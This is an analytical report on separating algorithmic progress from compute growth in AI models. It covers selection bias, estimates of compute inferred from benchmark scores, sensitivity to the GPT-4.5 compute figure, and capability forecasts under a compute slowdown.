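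Developers with better algorithms may use more or less compute than their rivals, and either pattern biases statistical estimates of how much each contributes. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, simulated this with true data-efficiency gains of 45% a year. The estimated gain was only 16.5% when better algorithms went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% with the opposite correlation.

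Whitfill also noticed that the 2024 study estimated the effect of more data on model performance at 0.04, about a ninth of the 0.37 found in controlled experiments. On a first pass, this suggests that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would reduce 3x a year to 1.13x. Measurement error is an unlikely explanation, because shrinking the estimate that much would require errors in recorded dataset size with a standard deviation nearly three times that of the real differences. Whitfill warns that the two results could differ for many other reasons, and the original study attributes the gap to the scale of its models.

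The value of an algorithm can also depend on how much compute a developer uses. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer was equivalent to using 6.3 times as much compute at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Most later changes to the transformer brought small gains that did not grow with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they could account for (measured on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

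If the study is right, part of what other studies call algorithmic progress comes from using the same few ideas with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the study's projected gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400x (3.5x a year) with the actual growth in compute, but 155x (1.9x a year) if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The main weakness is that the study's experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the projection.

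### Compute figures inferred from test scores

When Epoch AI infers a secret model's compute from its benchmark scores, it assumes a relationship between the two. With the simple line above and a reference group whose algorithms have quality b_ref, the estimate is

log10 C_est = (capability − b_ref) / k

An analyst who later uses this figure to calculate the model's algorithmic quality, as capability − k × log10 C_est, will always get b_ref. The model will appear exactly as efficient as the reference group, whatever its true efficiency. For example, if a developer used 10^25 FLOP with algorithms six times as efficient as the reference group's, the database would list 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the analyst would find no algorithmic progress.

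Such points also fall exactly on the assumed line, so they make compute look like a better predictor of capability than it is. If half the models released after the reference group had such estimates, true progress of 6x a year would appear as about 2.4x. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude these estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute.

Excluding models without good compute estimates removes leading models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the largest models that remain may be unusually inefficient. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one capability level, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute, and algorithms did not improve that much in a week. OpenAI's o1 was earlier than either and may have used less compute than Grok 3, but Scher left it out because he lacked a good estimate.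 When he removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x a year and the median stayed at 16x.

### What a tenfold difference in compute is worth

On Ho and colleagues' scale, ten times as much compute with the same algorithms adds about 0.39 units. That is 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or eight months of progress at the frontier. Estimates from the three Llama families range from six to ten months. The study also converts its scale to time horizons, which measure how long a person takes to do tasks that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Ten times as much compute makes the time horizon about four times as long. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, a difference that 3.3 times as much compute would produce.

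Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. A model that scored 50% would score 69%, and one that scored 80% would score 90%. Among major developers' models, the effect was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. Returns may diminish with scale, but errors in the compute estimates could also contribute to this gap by shrinking the measured effect for the larger half, which includes closed models whose compute is poorly known.

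Compute is also far from a complete explanation. After Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still matched models at the 10th percentile that used 41 times as much compute. Some of this spread may be measurement error. Threefold errors throughout would mean the true ratio was about 27, and tenfold errors would produce a ratio of 37 even if the models were equally efficient.

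A single bad estimate can change the conclusion about what drives the frontier. Mertens and colleagues measure frontier progress from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. For GPT-4.5 they use 10^27.6 FLOP, based on figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai that they call very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates are 15 to 62 times lower. The table keeps Mertens and colleagues' value of 0.79 per order of magnitude (OOM) and changes only the compute figure.

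| Compute of GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Increase since Llama 2 70B | Gain due to compute (log-odds) | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^27 (LifeArchitect.ai) | 5,000x | 2.9 | 115% |
| 2.7 × 10^26 (chips and time) | 340x | 2.0 | 79% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 (benchmark scores) | 81x | 1.5 | 59% |

With the highest figure, compute explains more than the whole gain, which implies that GPT-4.5 is an inefficient model. With the middle figure, most of that apparent inefficiency disappears. The lowest figure is circular and should not be used here. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models from LifeArchitect.ai and still found that compute was the largest cause of frontier progress, so their main conclusion does not depend on GPT-4.5, although the exact share of progress attributed to compute does.

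### From a compute forecast to a capability forecast

A correct forecast of training compute is not enough to forecast capability, because algorithmic progress can speed up or slow down independently. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their test for accelerations had an average false alarm rate of 38% in simulations where the growth rate did not change, but time horizons show a similar acceleration. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. Epoch AI also says that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

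If compute growth and algorithmic progress both continue at their past rates, a forecaster can extend the capability trend without knowing how much each contributes. Their relative contributions matter when compute growth changes. Suppose it falls from 4.5x to 2x a year for three years. Of the slower-growth cases below, the first three use different values of k and assume that algorithms keep improving at their past rate. The last uses a formula from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), in which progress slows in proportion to compute growth.

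| Assumption | Capability gained in three years | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth stays at 4.5x | 1.65 units | none |
| Growth falls to 2x, k from Llama 3.1 | 1.36 units | 6 months |
| Growth falls to 2x, average k of the three families | 1.24 units | 9 months |
| Growth falls to 2x, k from all models | 1.11 units | 12 months |
| Growth falls to 2x, progress in proportion | 0.76 units | 19 months |

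All five rows assume future compute is known exactly, yet the predicted delay from the same slowdown ranges from 6 to 19 months. The proportional formula may be too pessimistic because it does not allow for algorithms improving independently of compute. The other cases may be too optimistic if researchers need more compute to find and exploit new ideas.

If all the compute estimates were ten times too high, or all ten times too low, none of these forecasts would change, provided the forecaster fitted the line to those same estimates. If the forecaster fitted the line to one set of estimates but took the starting figure from another set that runs ten times higher, the capability forecast would be about eight months too far ahead.
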